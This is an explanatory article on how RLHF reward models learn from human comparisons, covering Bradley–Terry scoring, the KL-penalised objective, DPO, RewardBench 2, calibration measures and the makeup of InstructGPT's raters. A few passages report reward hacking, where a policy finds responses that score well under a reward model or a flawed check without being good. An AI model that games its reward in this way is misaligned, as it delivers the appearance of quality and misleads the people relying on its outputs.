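# Reward models and the diversity of human feedback in RLHF

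## How does a reward model learn to rank responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. It suits goals that are hard to write as a formula but easy to recognise in an example. Few people could define a tactful answer, but most can say which of two answers is more tactful. Human raters first compare responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to give any response a single score. The language model then trains on new prompts and shifts towards responses that score well. No person judges the responses in this last stage, so the language model learns the raters' preferences only through the reward model's scores, and errors in those scores tend to cause faults in the finished system.

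Researchers developed the method around 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and later applied it to summarising text. Most people first encountered its results in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

### The three stages

RLHF starts from a language model trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of web text. Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies the right name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant breeding.

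In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the method that became standard. Their model, InstructGPT, was the forerunner of ChatGPT.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to some 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those responses. The fine-tuned model generates most of the responses that raters later compare, and it is the starting point for both the reward model and the policy. "Policy" is the usual name for the language model during reinforcement learning, seen as a probability distribution over responses.

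Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine responses, which produced between six and thirty-six pairs. The reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next token. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if each were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, both to save computing power and because training at the larger size could be unstable.

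The third stage, reinforcement learning, needs prompts but no human labels. InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts at this stage. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, fit a new reward model and train the policy again.

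Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3.

### From choices to scores

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of ideal answers or scores, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one. Many rating interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one response, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. Meta's Llama 2 team included the strength of preference in the loss, but the Llama 3 team dropped the extra term because it no longer helped much. A "chosen" response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

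The step from choices to scores rests on an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every item has a positive strength $p$, and the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, gives the form that reward models use. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. If two responses to the same prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$, have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

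$$\Pr(\text{a rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2), \qquad\text{where}\quad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores, the reward gap, into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and as the gap grows, the probability approaches but never reaches 100%.

The formula restricts which preferences the model can represent, because the gaps between scores must add up. If raters prefer A to B by a gap of 0.8, and B to C by another 0.8, the model must predict a gap of 1.6 between A and C, which means that raters choose A over C 83% of the time. Actual raters may not behave that way. The formula is a convenient approximation that has worked well in practice, and a later section covers what happens to it when raters want different things.

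Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. That is the same as minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

For example, if the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8. Since $\sigma(0.8)\approx 0.69$, the model predicts a 69% probability that a rater will pick A. The loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the rater picks A and $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$ if the rater picks B. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.31 if the rater picks A and 0.69 if the rater picks B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than twice as much as an expected one. When the rater makes a choice that the model already predicted with near-certainty, the scores hardly change.

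The reward model therefore gives probabilities as well as a ranking. The gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scored one. The next section covers calibration, which is how closely these probabilities match how often raters choose each response.

### Why only the gaps matter

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 101.2 and 100.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the prediction is still 69% and the loss does not change. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether the reward model's scores should be near 1 or near 100.

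Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the preferences a reward model predicts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt.

A raw score means very little on its own. A response that scores 3 on a question about tax is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a request for a poem, because the loss does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale. Developers who want a score of zero to have a meaning have to set the zero point themselves. Before reinforcement learning began, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's output so that the contractors' own written responses averaged zero.

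Doubling every score, however, widens the gap in the example to 1.6 and raises the predicted probability from 69% to 83%. The order of the responses stays the same, but the reward model's prediction about the raters has changed, and the policy will respond to the new scores differently.

### What the policy does with the scores

The obvious objective for the third stage would be to make the average reward as high as possible. That goes wrong because the reward model has only seen responses of a certain kind. Far from those, its scores can be high for no good reason, and a policy that trains hard enough will find such places. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

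$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that the policy itself produces, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of departure: a smaller $\beta$ lets the reward pull the policy further. The penalty also helps to keep the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer per prompt. (Notation varies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the penalty with $\beta^{-1}$, so in their formulas a larger $\beta$ means a weaker hold.)

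This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm shows why. For each prompt, the objective then equals $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, plus a constant that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is maximized at $\pi=\pi^*$.

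The optimal policy takes the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by 0.8, the higher-scoring one becomes about 2.2 times as likely as the other when $\beta=1$, and about 5 times as likely when $\beta=0.5$. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt again leaves the policy unchanged, because the rescaling cancels it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions differing only by a constant for each prompt yield the same predicted preferences and the same optimal policy.

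Although the answer is known exactly, reinforcement learning is used because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which nobody can compute. PPO approaches the solution by sampling responses and adjusting the policy a little at a time.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which expresses the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when this expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the raters' choices can train the policy directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

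### Testing whether the ranking is right

The simplest test of a reward model is to hold back some comparisons and count how often the model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters in the training groups and 69.6% for raters in the held-out group.

Those figures are not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve, but the raters themselves agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The reward model could still have fallen short of the best possible score, because a predictor that always names the more popular response will match a random rater at least as often as two random raters match each other. A rough calculation, which is not from the paper and assumes that raters choose independently, gives a range for that best score. If every pair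 of responses split the raters in the same proportion, agreement of 72.6% would imply a split of about 84 to 16, and a perfect predictor would score 84%. If the raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, a perfect predictor would score only about 73%. The reward model was therefore somewhere between nearly perfect and eleven points below the best possible score, and we can't tell where from the published averages.

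Benchmarks avoid this difficulty by using questions with defensible right answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user queries that had not appeared in earlier tests. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses, only one of them correct, and earns a point if the correct one scores highest. Guessing yields 25%, compared with 50% on a test with two responses, which leaves more room to tell good models from mediocre ones. The table lists the six domains and the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average (84.1) in the paper's comparison.

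| Domain | Prompts | What counts as correct | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language-model judges both find the response accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program confirms that the response obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | The answer is right, by majority vote and then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The response complies or declines as a rubric requires, with a manual check | 96.7 |
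| Focus | 495 | The response answers the actual prompt and not a slightly altered one | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers, with a manual check | 81.2 |

The Ties domain is the only part of the benchmark where the size of the gap between scores counts as well as its sign. Its prompts have several right answers. For example, red and green are both correct when a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a good reward model should give them similar scores. The result depends on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

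A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it picks among finished responses better than it predicts the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests (best-of-N sampling), and average benchmark score correlated with average result at 0.87. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. Very weak reward models produced weak policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached on the same preference data. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even for reward models near the top of the ranking. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good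 RLHF. That seems right, and the formula for $\pi^*$ suggests that this is partly because the policy responds to the size of the gaps between rewards, which a best-of-four test mostly doesn't measure.

Malik and colleagues preferred questions with right answers because preference labels would have brought someone's subjective judgement into the benchmark. They also kept the safety prompts conservative where users might differ about what a model should do. These choices make the test cleaner, but they also make a score of 84 weak evidence about how a reward model treats prompts on which reasonable people disagree.

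### Reward models in 2026

In 2022, training after pre-training centred on human comparisons. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert treats them as one component among several and places the main innovation in reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. A program can test whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether a text obeys a formal constraint, and the result serves as the reward. This method doesn't use a learned model of human taste, so the policy can't exploit errors in one, though it may still exploit a flawed check.

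This method got its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in late 2024 from the Tülu 3 project, in which Lambert took part. Tülu 3 used it as a final step on about 10,000 prompts, after a stage with roughly a million preference pairs. The method was central to training DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, but R1's last stage combined checkable rewards for reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general requests. This division makes sense because no program can check whether a reply to an anxious user was kind enough. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and people can be expected to differ on both.

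Automatic checks can supply comparisons too. A developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, label the first "chosen" and the second "rejected", and train an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on these pairs.

The other big change is AI feedback, in which a language model receives the instructions a human rater would have received and picks the better response. Developers can use its judgments to train a reward model or a DPO policy, or use them directly as the reward. The main attraction is lower cost. Lambert says a small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and notes that many new teams skip human data altogether.

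Lambert thinks AI judges tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Results from Malik and colleagues support this, but only by a narrow margin. The Skywork reward model scored highest at 84.1, while a language model specialised for judging scored 82.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 79.5 overall but beat Skywork by 12 points on mathematics. General-purpose models have improved a lot since then, so the ranking may well be different now.

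Rubrics are a more structured form of AI feedback. A judge model receives a list of criteria, often written for the specific prompt, and assesses the response against them. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses these structured scores as the reward for training in reasoning. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) compares rubric-based judges with other methods on RewardBench 2 and classifies the ways rubrics fail.

According to Lambert, nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of the preference data behind their current models comes from people, and as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully public human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. People are still involved when AI judges do the ranking, because someone has to write the instructions, the rubric or, in Anthropic's constitutional AI, the list of principles that the judge applies. Halpern and colleagues point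 out that such a constitution itself combines different people's principles, and that someone must still decide what to do when two principles conflict.

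## What does it mean for a reward model to be calibrated, and how well calibrated are they?

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often raters prefer each response. Suppose it gives the higher-scored response a 70% chance of winning in each of 1,000 pairs. If the model is calibrated, raters will choose the higher-scored response in about 700 of them. If they choose it in only 550, the model is overconfident.

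A reward model can rank responses well and still be badly calibrated. Doubling every score, for instance, doesn't affect accuracy but changes the predicted probabilities, and the old and new probabilities can't both be right. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. If a model gives every response a 50% chance of beating any other, its probabilities are correct on average, since each pair has one winner and one loser, but they don't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

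Recognising unfamiliar prompts is a separate ability from calibration. A prediction of 50% might mean that raters are divided, for instance over whether a eulogy should contain jokes, or that the training data contained nothing like the prompt. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, and more ratings would resolve only the second. A single probability doesn't distinguish between them, and an ordinary reward model may well predict 95% on a prompt unlike anything in its training data.

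*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich of ways to estimate uncertainty in a reward model's scores, separates this uncertainty from disagreement among raters. It represents disagreement with the Bradley–Terry probability and uncertainty with a range around each score. Suppose the scores from the previous section, 1.2 for response A and 0.4 for response B, could each be off by 0.5 in either direction. The reward gap could then be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.8, and the probability that a rater prefers A anywhere from 45% to 86%. The best estimate is still 69%, but most raters might prefer B.

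### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It requires a set of predictions and the choices that raters went on to make. The researcher sorts the predictions into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the fraction that came true. ECE is the average of these differences, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

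$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|f_m-\bar p_m\big|.$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall into bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ is their average, and $f_m$ is the fraction that came true.

Suppose a reward model makes 100 predictions at 0.9, of which 75 are correct, and 100 at 0.6, of which 58 are correct. The gaps between predicted probability and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.02. Each bin holds half the predictions, so ECE is $0.5\times0.15+0.5\times0.02=0.085$, an average gap of 8.5 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the predictions at 0.9.

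A reliability diagram plots the same information, with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The two points in the example, (0.9, 0.75) and (0.6, 0.58), lie below it.

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. If the researcher always asks for the probability that the first response wins, the first response wins every time and the diagram is meaningless. *RewardUQ* therefore counts each pair twice, once in each order, so a 90% prediction that A beats B is also a 10% prediction that B beats A. An overconfident model's line is then flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right.

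ECE has known weaknesses. Its value depends on where the bins begin and end, and errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the cancellation with weather forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on two equally common kinds of day, but it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. The forecast is right on average, though it is wrong for each kind of day. Similarly, a reward model could overestimate how much raters agree about poems, underestimate how much they agree about tax advice, and still have an ECE of zero.

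### What counts as correct when raters disagree?

Computing ECE requires labeling one response in each pair as correct. When raters disagree, that label can reasonably go to either the response the majority prefers or the one a randomly chosen rater prefers. Over many pairs, the second method reflects the share of raters who prefer each response.

A reward model can be well calibrated against individual raters' choices and poorly calibrated against majority votes, or the reverse. For example, if each of 100 response pairs would split a large pool of raters 70 to 30, a model that gives the more popular response 70% every time has an ECE of zero against individual choices. Its ECE against majority votes is 0.30, because the more popular response wins all 100 votes and 70% is far too low. A model that gives the more popular response 98% every time has an ECE of 0.02 against majority votes and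 0.28 against individual choices.

Majority votes can't distinguish a response that nearly everyone likes from one that wins narrowly. That distinction matters a great deal if the system is to serve people who want different things, and Thies and colleagues give it as a reason to want calibrated reward models. Majority votes are still a sensible target for a developer who only needs to know which response most people prefer.

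### Why reward models become overconfident

Most training pairs have a hard label, which records which response won but not how many other raters would have agreed. The loss for such a pair is about 0.05 when the winner's reward exceeds the loser's by 3, and under 0.01 when it does so by 5. The loss keeps falling as this gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

If ten raters judge a pair of responses and seven choose A, the average loss is lowest at a reward gap of about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% probability that A is preferred. Widening the gap to 3 raises the average loss from 0.61 to 0.95, because the three dissenting votes then incur a much larger loss.

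Hard labels don't produce overconfidence by themselves. If the data contain thousands of similar pairs, and raters choose the rhyming poem in 70% of them, a reward model that can't tell these pairs apart has to give them all the same probability, and the loss is lowest at 70%. Overconfidence arises when a model is large enough to memorise individual pairs. It can then fit a wide reward gap to each pair in favour of whichever response the rater chose, and it tends to produce similarly wide gaps on new pairs, where they are often wrong. Reward models do overfit, as Ouyang and colleagues found with theirs.

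*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the large gaps in score that the Bradley–Terry loss creates as beneficial for reinforcement learning, since they give the policy a strong signal. That is probably true for pairs with a clear winner. But where raters would split, a large gap overstates how many of them prefer the favoured response, and the policy then shifts further towards it than their choices justify.

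### What researchers have measured

Thies and colleagues tested the calibration of the reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They excluded two models because they were trained by another method and their scores therefore didn't translate into probabilities. They also dropped the Ties domain because its prompts have several right answers. For each remaining prompt, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items, to convert a reward model's scores for the four responses into each response's probability of being the best. They pooled all the probabilities into ten equal-width bins and computed ECE.

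The paper's appendix gives each response's probability as its score divided by the sum of the four scores, but it is unclear whether those scores are raw rewards. The formula works for positive strengths, but a Bradley–Terry reward has to be exponentiated first. If the researchers used raw rewards, the probabilities they measured were not the ones the models had learned to predict.

Thies and colleagues found that well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The correlation between the two rankings was strong but imperfect, and the link was strongest in Focus and Safety and weakest in mathematics and precise instruction following. They suggest that answers in Focus and Safety can be partly correct, and a model's confidence can reflect how correct they are, whereas a small mistake can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

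Part of this correlation may be automatic. If an overconfident model always gives its top-ranked response nearly 100% and the other three nearly nothing, its ECE under the pooling method is half its error rate (own arithmetic, assuming that its mistakes fall evenly on the other three). Across models of that kind, ECE would correlate perfectly with accuracy, however little their probabilities meant. At the opposite extreme, a model that gives all four responses 25% has an ECE of zero, because exactly one in four is correct.

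*RewardUQ* covers more ground, with four methods that each produce a score and a range around it:

- Twenty small networks read the output of one shared language model, and the spread of their scores sets the range.
- Eight lightly modified copies of the language model do the same. Each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights.
- A single model trained by DPO scores each response twenty times, with random parts of its final layer switched off each time.
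- A Bayesian method estimates how well the training data pin down the weights of the final layer.

The researchers trained these on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They started from either general-purpose Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork models already tuned as reward models. They tested the trained models on the original RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark Thies and colleagues used.

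ECE was typically below 0.10, and no method was best in every setting. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when they started from a Skywork model. The ranges around the scores were mostly reliable, although the twenty small networks gave much worse ranges at 32 billion parameters when they started from a general-purpose model. The researchers attributed the diminishing returns from larger models to greater overconfidence. Small models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, which makes a low ECE less impressive, and they were slightly overconfident on the few pairs where their predictions were further from 50%.

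These figures come from models selected partly for good calibration. Before ranking the training settings, the researchers discarded any with an ECE above 0.05 on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI judges. The results therefore show what careful tuning can achieve, and a reward model that nobody has checked may be considerably worse calibrated. The study didn't test whether better calibration leads to better policies.

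The lowest single figure comes from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, which replaces the single score with a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The language model reads a prompt and a response, and its next-token probabilities for the nine digits, rescaled to sum to one, form the distribution. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. A wide distribution indicates doubt, and one with two peaks can represent raters who disagree. An additional training method uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to concentrate a response's probability on ratings 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3.

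On RewardBench, the baseline model, Qwen-2.5-32B, had an ECE of 26.7%. The ordinal model of the same size reached 10.6%, and the version trained with quality labels reached 5.2%. It is hard to know how much of this improvement comes from the method. The baseline appears to be the plain language model without reward training, so the comparison doesn't show that an ordinal reward model is better calibrated than a Bradley–Terry one. The test also grouped ratings into the three quality levels and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. Only the best model had trained on labels of this kind.

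The ordinal approach doesn't remove the pressure towards certainty either. The paper includes a proof that its objective pushes the chosen response's probability towards the top rating and the rejected response's towards the bottom one. When the model has to supply a single reward, it takes the average rating, so a response that half the raters would give 1 and half would give 9 scores 5, the same as one that everyone finds mediocre.

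The ECE of 5.2% in this test can't be compared with the 8% in *RewardUQ*, because they measure different things. The model predicts a quality level in this test, the winner of a pair in *RewardUQ*, and the best of four responses on RewardBench 2. The correct answers also come from different sources. None of the three tests compares a predicted probability with the share of several raters who chose each response. They therefore offer some evidence that tuned reward models give reasonable probabilities of being right, but very little about whether a prediction of 70% means that 70% of people agree.

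### Adjusting the scores after training

Temperature scaling is the simplest remedy. The developer sets aside some comparisons, divides every score by the same number $T$, and chooses the $T$ that makes the choices in those comparisons most probable. In the example with an ECE of 0.085, the best $T$ is close to 2. Dividing by 2 halves the gaps between scores, which turns a prediction of 0.9 into 0.75 and one of 0.6 into 0.55, and ECE falls to about 0.015.

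Dividing all rewards by the same positive constant never changes which response scores higher, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. It also can't fix a model that is overconfident about poems and underconfident about tax, because it applies the same correction everywhere. In the formula for the optimal policy, dividing the rewards by 2 has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a developer who then tunes $\beta$ for the best-looking results may accidentally undo the correction's effect on the policy.

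Rescaling can't remove the restriction that gaps between scores must add up. Thies and colleagues found some evidence that this restriction matters, using small datasets of people's rankings of films and political parties. Separate classifiers for each pair of items were well calibrated after adjustment with a close relative of temperature scaling. Calibration became poor when the researchers fitted one strength per item to the same pairwise probabilities. They tested simple models rather than language-model reward models, but both have the same restriction.

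Another kind of adjustment deals with length. Reward models often give longer responses higher scores, whether or not the extra words are useful. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how much of a score length alone would predict, so that the developer can subtract it:

1. For each response, find the responses closest to it in length.
2. Fit a straight line relating score to length among these neighbours, giving the closest ones the most weight.
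3. Read off the score that the line predicts for a response of that length.
4. Repeat the fit with less weight on responses whose scores lie far from the line, so that a few odd cases don't distort it.

Suppose response A in the running example has 400 words and B has 200. The fitted lines predict a reward of 1.1 for 400 words and 0.5 for 200. Subtracting these predictions from the original rewards leaves A with 0.1 and B with −0.1. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A falls from 69% to 55%.

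"Calibration" is used more loosely here, to mean removing a bias rather than matching probabilities to frequencies. The adjusted 55% could be further from raters' actual choices than the original 69%, particularly if those raters like long responses. The method also doesn't distinguish padding from substance, so if the longer answers in a dataset really are more thorough, it removes some of the credit they deserve along with the bias.

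### Changing the labels or the loss

Soft labels address the cause of overconfidence more directly. Several raters judge the same pair, and the developer trains on the share $s$ who chose the first response, with the loss

$$-s\log\sigma(\text{gap})-(1-s)\log\sigma(-\text{gap}).$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(\text{gap})-s$, which is zero when the predicted probability equals the share $s$. Keeping each rater's vote as a separate training example gives the same average loss. Developers lose the information about how raters split only if they replace the votes with the majority decision.

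Using five raters per pair is expensive, because the same money then labels only a fifth as many pairs. Small panels are also noisy. If a large population would split 70 to 30 on a pair, three raters drawn at random will be unanimous 37% of the time, and the label will show no disagreement. Label smoothing is a cheaper substitute that replaces every hard label with a probability of something like 90%. It stops the reward gaps from growing without limit, but it treats obvious and contested pairs the same way. Even a perfect soft label records only how many raters disagreed, not who they were or whether the same people are in the minority every time.

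Margins are meant to make the gap between two responses' rewards reflect how much better one response is. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, argue that treating all pairs alike encourages overfitting when labels are noisy, as they expect labels to be for role-playing characters, the subject of their work. Their loss is $-\log\sigma(\text{gap}-m)$, where the margin $m$ is large if the reward model, when used to generate text, is much more likely to produce the chosen response than the rejected one. The loss therefore pushes for a wider gap on these pairs than on doubtful ones. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in ranking preferences.

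A simpler version multiplies the loss by a weight that depends on the difference in quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes a comparison with weights of 1, 3 and 10. On role-play data, the weights raised pairwise accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, and from 73.8% to 75.3% when training also included general data.

All these gains are in ranking, and a margin can make the predicted probabilities less accurate. Suppose raters split 70 to 30 on a pair of responses, and the loss subtracts a fixed margin of 1 from the reward gap whichever response a rater chose. The loss is then lowest when the two rewards differ by about 1.43, so the reward model predicts that 81% of raters prefer the more popular response, when only 70% do. A developer who uses margins should check calibration afterwards.

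### Using several reward models

To handle responses unlike those in the training data, a developer can use an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained from different random starting points and sometimes on different pairs of responses. Every model scores each response. The developer uses the average score as the reward and the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty due to unfamiliarity. During reinforcement learning, the developer can reduce the reward for responses with a wide spread or discard them. The developer can also use the spread to choose the pairs for which another human judgement would be most useful.

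Only the gaps between responses' scores matter in training, so two reward models can agree on every gap and still give the same response very different scores. The spread between their scores would then be large without reflecting any disagreement about which response is better. To counter this, the ensembles in *RewardUQ* include an extra term in the loss that pulls the scores towards zero.

A wide spread in an ensemble's scores is good evidence that the scores are unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because models that learn from the same data can share the same mistake. If all the raters favoured confident-sounding answers, every member of the ensemble will probably favour them too. *RewardUQ* cites 2024 work by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score well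 without being good.

Ensembles can also represent disagreement among people, if they are trained to. Thies and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Halpern and others to fit a set of reward functions whose combined prediction matches how the raters split. An ordinary ensemble doesn't do this, because each member learns from the pooled choices of all the raters.

### Calibrated to whom?

Temperature scaling, soft labels, margins and ensembles all rely on the choices of whoever rated the data. Suppose that 70% of a company's raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, but only 45% of the public would. A reward model that predicts 70% is calibrated to the raters but 25 points too high for the public. The usual test on held-out comparisons won't reveal this error, because those comparisons come from the same raters as the training data. More ratings from them would only make the estimate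 of 70% more precise. The developer would have to ask people outside this group to discover the error.

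## Whose judgements go into preference data?

Preference data can be narrow because the raters are few or alike, because the prompts cover a limited range, or because the candidate responses are too similar to reveal differences in taste. Recruiting a wider range of raters addresses only the first of these causes. A company could hire a representative sample of the public and still learn little about how people differ if it asked them only about spreadsheet formulas or showed them pairs of nearly identical replies.

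When raters are similar, the reward model is calibrated to them and not to the public. When prompts cover a narrow range of subjects, the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest, such as religion if no prompt touches on it. Similar responses hide disagreements among raters. Suppose half the raters want warmth and half want brevity, but both candidate replies are brief and neither is warm. The raters will choose on some other ground, such as a spelling mistake, and will probably agree. A developer could easily mistake their high agreement rate for shared preferences.

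Lambert shows an example in which ChatGPT offered him two responses from different test versions that were very similar in content. RLHF encourages this similarity because developers prefer to collect comparisons of responses from the model they are training or a closely related one. They do so because each model writes in its own way, and Lambert cites research that found these comparisons particularly important for effective RLHF. But responses from one model tend to resemble each other, so the data best suited to training may be poor at revealing how people differ. The Community Alignment dataset, covered in a later section, uses deliberately varied responses for this reason.

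### The raters behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues describe their raters in unusual detail. OpenAI found the roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. For legal reasons it could not hire by demographic group, so it selected them with a screening test. It measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, with a cutoff of roughly 75%, and about which responses were better. It also graded the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts, with a cutoff of roughly 6 out of 7, and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for.

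Nineteen of the raters answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. Each person accounts for about five percentage points, so the figures give only a rough picture. The 21 raters who answered a similar survey for an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American, so a company's pool can evidently change a lot between projects.

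These raters had to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, not just pick what they liked. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, and to reverse that order in the final evaluations. In the published instructions, which come from the evaluations, OpenAI suggests that raters decide borderline cases by asking which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. The researchers also answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of its labellers and researchers, not to "human values" in any broader sense.

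A second group of raters from the same two suppliers, who hadn't taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original raters. Selecting people partly for agreement with the researchers evidently didn't make them agree with one another more, though the two groups may have judged different responses. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. This is decent evidence that the model hadn't just learned the quirks of 40 individuals, but weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer, because both groups came through the same suppliers.

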